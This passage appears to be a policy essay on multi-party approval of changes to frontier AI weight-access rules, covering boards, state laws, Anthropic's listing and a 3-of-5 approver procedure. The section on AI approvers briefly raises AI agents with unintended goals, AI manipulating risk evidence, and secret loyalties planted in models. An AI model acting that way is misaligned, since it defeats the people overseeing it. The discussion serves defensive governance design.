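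For AI research that could be misused, Forethought suggests that a company could allow the work, log it, and later compare it with the official duties of whoever did it. Or the company could train its models to refuse such work until several people sign off. Projects that use a lot of computing power could need more signatures, because they are more likely to produce a powerful model that lacks safeguards or is secretly loyal to someone.

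Forethought comes closest to proposing a higher bar for rule changes when it discusses autonomous weapons. It suggests requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of weapons, and more people to approve bigger changes in strategic objectives. An order is like ordinary access, and an objective is like a rule because it shapes many later orders. Forethought's reason is the scale of the possible harm, which also supports requiring more approvers for broad rule changes than for narrow ones.

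Forethought also wants to spread access and oversight widely. It says no small group of executives should have much stronger AI research capabilities than everyone else. If a company doesn't share a powerful capability with trusted outsiders, it should at least let them monitor how that capability is used. Forethought's list of trusted parties includes the board, many employees, auditors, members of several political parties in government, and journalists.

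*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes dividing the work between two bodies. An internal team tests each advanced model before staff can use it and implements the technical access restrictions. An independent board then reads the team's results and decides whether the company may use the model internally. If it approves, the board writes the policy on who may use the model and for what purpose.

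This board would hold real power over access rules because it would write the main rule. The internal team would still control the settings, so the board would need a way to check that the settings match the policy. Stix and colleagues suggest regular audits of permissions, dashboards that track use, and alerts about unusual access. These would find a mismatch after it appeared, but to prevent one, the software would have to refuse any setting the board hadn't approved.

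The board could consist of outside experts or, as AI becomes more of a national security concern, officials from a government agency. If the experts stay in charge, a government agency could still review sensitive information and "vet and veto" certain decisions. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that other people may be able to disband or overrule an outside board, and cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

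One objection to outside approvers is that they make secrets harder to keep. An approver has to know what a rule protects and how in order to judge a change to it, and each new approver is another person for a spy to target. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies send regulators the details of their defenses against insider threats in a confidential annex. Stix and colleagues would also give the public only high-level information, partly to avoid encouraging a race between companies.

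Having outsiders judge every edit to the access rules would be too slow. The board that Stix and colleagues describe would mostly make a few large decisions about each model, so it could take days over them. If it took as long over 20 strict rule changes a year, it would delay the urgent ones.

The most serious objection to giving an outsider a veto is that the outsider can use it for other purposes. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raises this concern about governments, which could use an arbitrary veto over model releases as leverage over a company. The objection is stronger because Forethought's list of likely coup leaders includes heads of state. Giving one government office the final decision might protect the public from abuse by a company's chief executive but expose it to abuse by a president.

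Forethought sees a similar danger in committees. If a company trained widely used, superhuman AI systems to defer completely to a committee's reading of their rules, the committee could use them to seize power. A panel that approves access rules would have much less power, but it would be hard to remove if it could also choose its own members and rewrite its own mandate.

These objections are strongest against a permanent veto. An outsider who can only delay a change for a few days, while the directors find out about it, has much less leverage over the company. The company can also let several outsiders see records of who approved what without giving any of them a vote.

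### What a board controls

A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, so it seems like the natural check on one. But that power can be far removed from control over a storage system's settings, as Anthropic's plans for its stock market listing show.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 to offer shares to the public, describes a division of control between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

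No co-founder controls that 50.1% alone. According to Lichtenberg, if most of them can't agree on how to vote, the votes follow the split among public shareholders. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes a trust that picks four of seven directors and can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers. The trust can therefore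 veto an important decision, but this gives trustees no control over line 4.

The trust influences line 4 only through a series of people. The trustees choose directors, the directors supervise the chief executive, the chief executive directs other executives, and one of them manages the people who run the storage system. The chief executive can order the storage administrator to change the rule in one phone call, and if the administrator complies, the directors can punish that only after they hear about it.

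Vacancies can also weaken a board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board before the listing, when one of the trust's four seats was empty. The trust and the shareholders had each chosen three directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Directors would be poor judges of most rule changes. They are better placed to appoint the approvers, set their pay and receive alerts directly from the software. A company could enforce the board's power over appointments by having the approval system reject any new approver until a non-executive director confirms them.

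### What state laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical text on AI developers' internal use of their models, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Both laws require frontier developers to publish a plan that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must consider whether their safeguards are adequate before they use a model extensively internally. They must also report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

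The laws require a developer to follow its plan but set no minimum standard for what the plan contains. If a developer promised in its plan that three people would approve any change to the weights store's rule, it would have to keep that promise. A developer whose plan didn't mention rule changes could apparently leave line 4 as it is, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less.

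Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could ask who can change the approval rules and try a harmless change to see whether the software blocks it. But an annual audit can find a weakness many months after somebody has used it, and it doesn't involve an outsider in individual approvals.

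None of the three laws appears to require a second approver for rule changes, but regulators could still learn a good deal from developers' reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers report how many people have each level of access and where they use multi-party authorization. A regulator could also ask for the minimum number of people needed to change the authorization requirements.

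### Can an AI system be an approver?

An AI reviewer could read every line of an edit, respond at any hour and have no career at stake. Companies are already considering AI for related work. Stix and colleagues suggest treating an internal AI system as a user with its own identity and access rights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers disclose any AI involvement in high-stakes decisions, such as approving training runs.

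The main weakness of an AI reviewer is that anyone who can edit its instructions or replace it with another model controls its vote. Any change to the reviewer would therefore need the same approval as a change to the list of human approvers.

Using more copies of the same model as approvers doesn't add independent votes. A dishonest administrator could try different wordings on a private copy until one worked, then submit that wording to all of them. If the requester is an AI agent built on the same model, it may share a blind spot with the approvers, or a goal that their developer didn't intend. Anthropic expects that advanced AI may be able to manipulate the evidence people use to judge its risks, and an approval request is that kind of evidence.

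Counting an AI system toward a 3-of-5 threshold would reduce the number of people who must agree from three to two. It would be safer to let the AI delay a change but not approve it. If the AI wrongly objected to 10% of the 20 strict changes in a year, people would have to review two of them again. The extra review would be worthwhile if the AI sometimes found a harmful effect that all the approvers had missed.

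AI agents also make human approvers more necessary. A chief executive who wants to misuse a system today usually needs help from engineers, who might refuse or tell someone. Forethought warns that once AI does most of the research, an executive could ask the AI to build secret loyalties into the next model. Forethought proposes that AI systems in private organizations refuse to help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. Such refusals are worth having, but an executive with access to a version without safeguards could avoid them, whereas a requirement for human approval outside the model would still apply.

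### Three approvers out of five, and a witness

Suppose the frontier developer appoints five approvers for the weights store's rule. They work in infrastructure, security, safety research, legal and internal audit. The first four report to different executives, and the internal auditor reports to the board. The board also hires an outside firm as a witness. The procedure is as follows:

1. The requester submits the exact change, and the software lists everyone who would gain or lose access. The requester can't vote.
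2. Three of the five approve it within 48 hours. Silence counts as rejection.
3. The witness phones the three separately, on numbers that it collected from them in person. It asks each one whether they voted and whether anybody put pressure on them.
4. If all three confirm their votes and report no pressure, the witness enters a code and the change takes effect. Otherwise the witness holds the change for up to seven days and informs the directors who aren't executives. The change lapses unless they approve it.
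5. Only those directors can appoint or remove an approver or end the witness's contract. If an approver leaves, the seat stays empty until the directors fill it, and the threshold stays at three.
6. In an emergency, two on-call engineers from different teams can suspend accounts or restore the previous approved version of the rule for four hours. They can't copy weights, change the approvers or alter the logs.

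Changing the procedure requires the same approvals, plus the directors' agreement. The approvers' accounts use a login service that the company's ordinary administrators don't run.

Opening the store under line 2 still takes only a reader and one approver. The company therefore has to apply the new procedure to copying whole models out of the store as well. Otherwise, a dishonest reader could bypass it by recruiting one approver.

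A dishonest storage administrator can no longer edit the rule alone, but could invent a good reason and submit a request. If each approver has a 20% chance of believing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of the five do is about 6%. But the approvers from legal and safety research may not understand the edit and may rely on the approver from infrastructure. If everyone follows that person, the chance rises to 20%. Listing the people who would gain access helps, because approvers can read the list without understanding the code.

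The witness wouldn't detect this lie, since the three approvers would sincerely confirm their votes. But if an administrator had reset their passwords and voted in their names, the approvers would expose the fraud when phoned by saying they had never seen the request.

Suppose the chief executive tells the approvers that a customer needs the change tonight and that anyone who objects is putting the company at risk. Three of them give in. The witness then calls each one privately. If each has an independent 40% chance of admitting the pressure, there is a 78% chance that at least one tells the witness, in which case the directors find out before the change takes effect.

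Firing approvers wouldn't help the chief executive much. With three seats empty, the remaining two approvers can't pass anything, so the store's access rule stays as it is until the directors act. But the chief executive could wait for the company to train its next model and have the weights saved in a store that the rule doesn't cover. To prevent this, the company needs a guardrail policy that blocks saving model weights outside the covered store, and changes to that policy need the same approval as changes to the rule.

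If most of the non-executive directors side with the chief executive, the change is approved. No internal arrangement can stop a leader whom the board supports, but this one ensures that the directors know what they are supporting and that an outside firm has a record of it.

At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the servers that run the company's public model lose access to the weights because of a mistake in a rule change that took effect on Friday. The chance of reaching three approvers within the hour is about even. The two on-call engineers restore the previous version of the rules in a few minutes, and the software alerts the approvers and the witness. If the approvers haven't agreed on a repair by the time the four hours run out, the engineers have to restore the old version again.

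If the login service is also down, the engineers need a way in that doesn't depend on it, such as two regularly tested hardware keys in separate safes.

Requiring a witness adds another way for a change to stall. Suppose the company can reach three of the five approvers within the deadline 99.1% of the time, and the witness 98% of the time. It can then reach everyone it needs for about 97% of changes. With 20 strict changes a year, roughly one would stall every two years, compared with one every six years without the witness.

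Emergency access also creates a risk. If the approvers tightened the rule because they suspected someone, two dishonest engineers could stage an outage and restore the looser version. The approvers should therefore be able to mark an old version as unsafe to restore. Even if they forgot to do so, the engineers would still need three approvals and the witness's code to copy a whole model.
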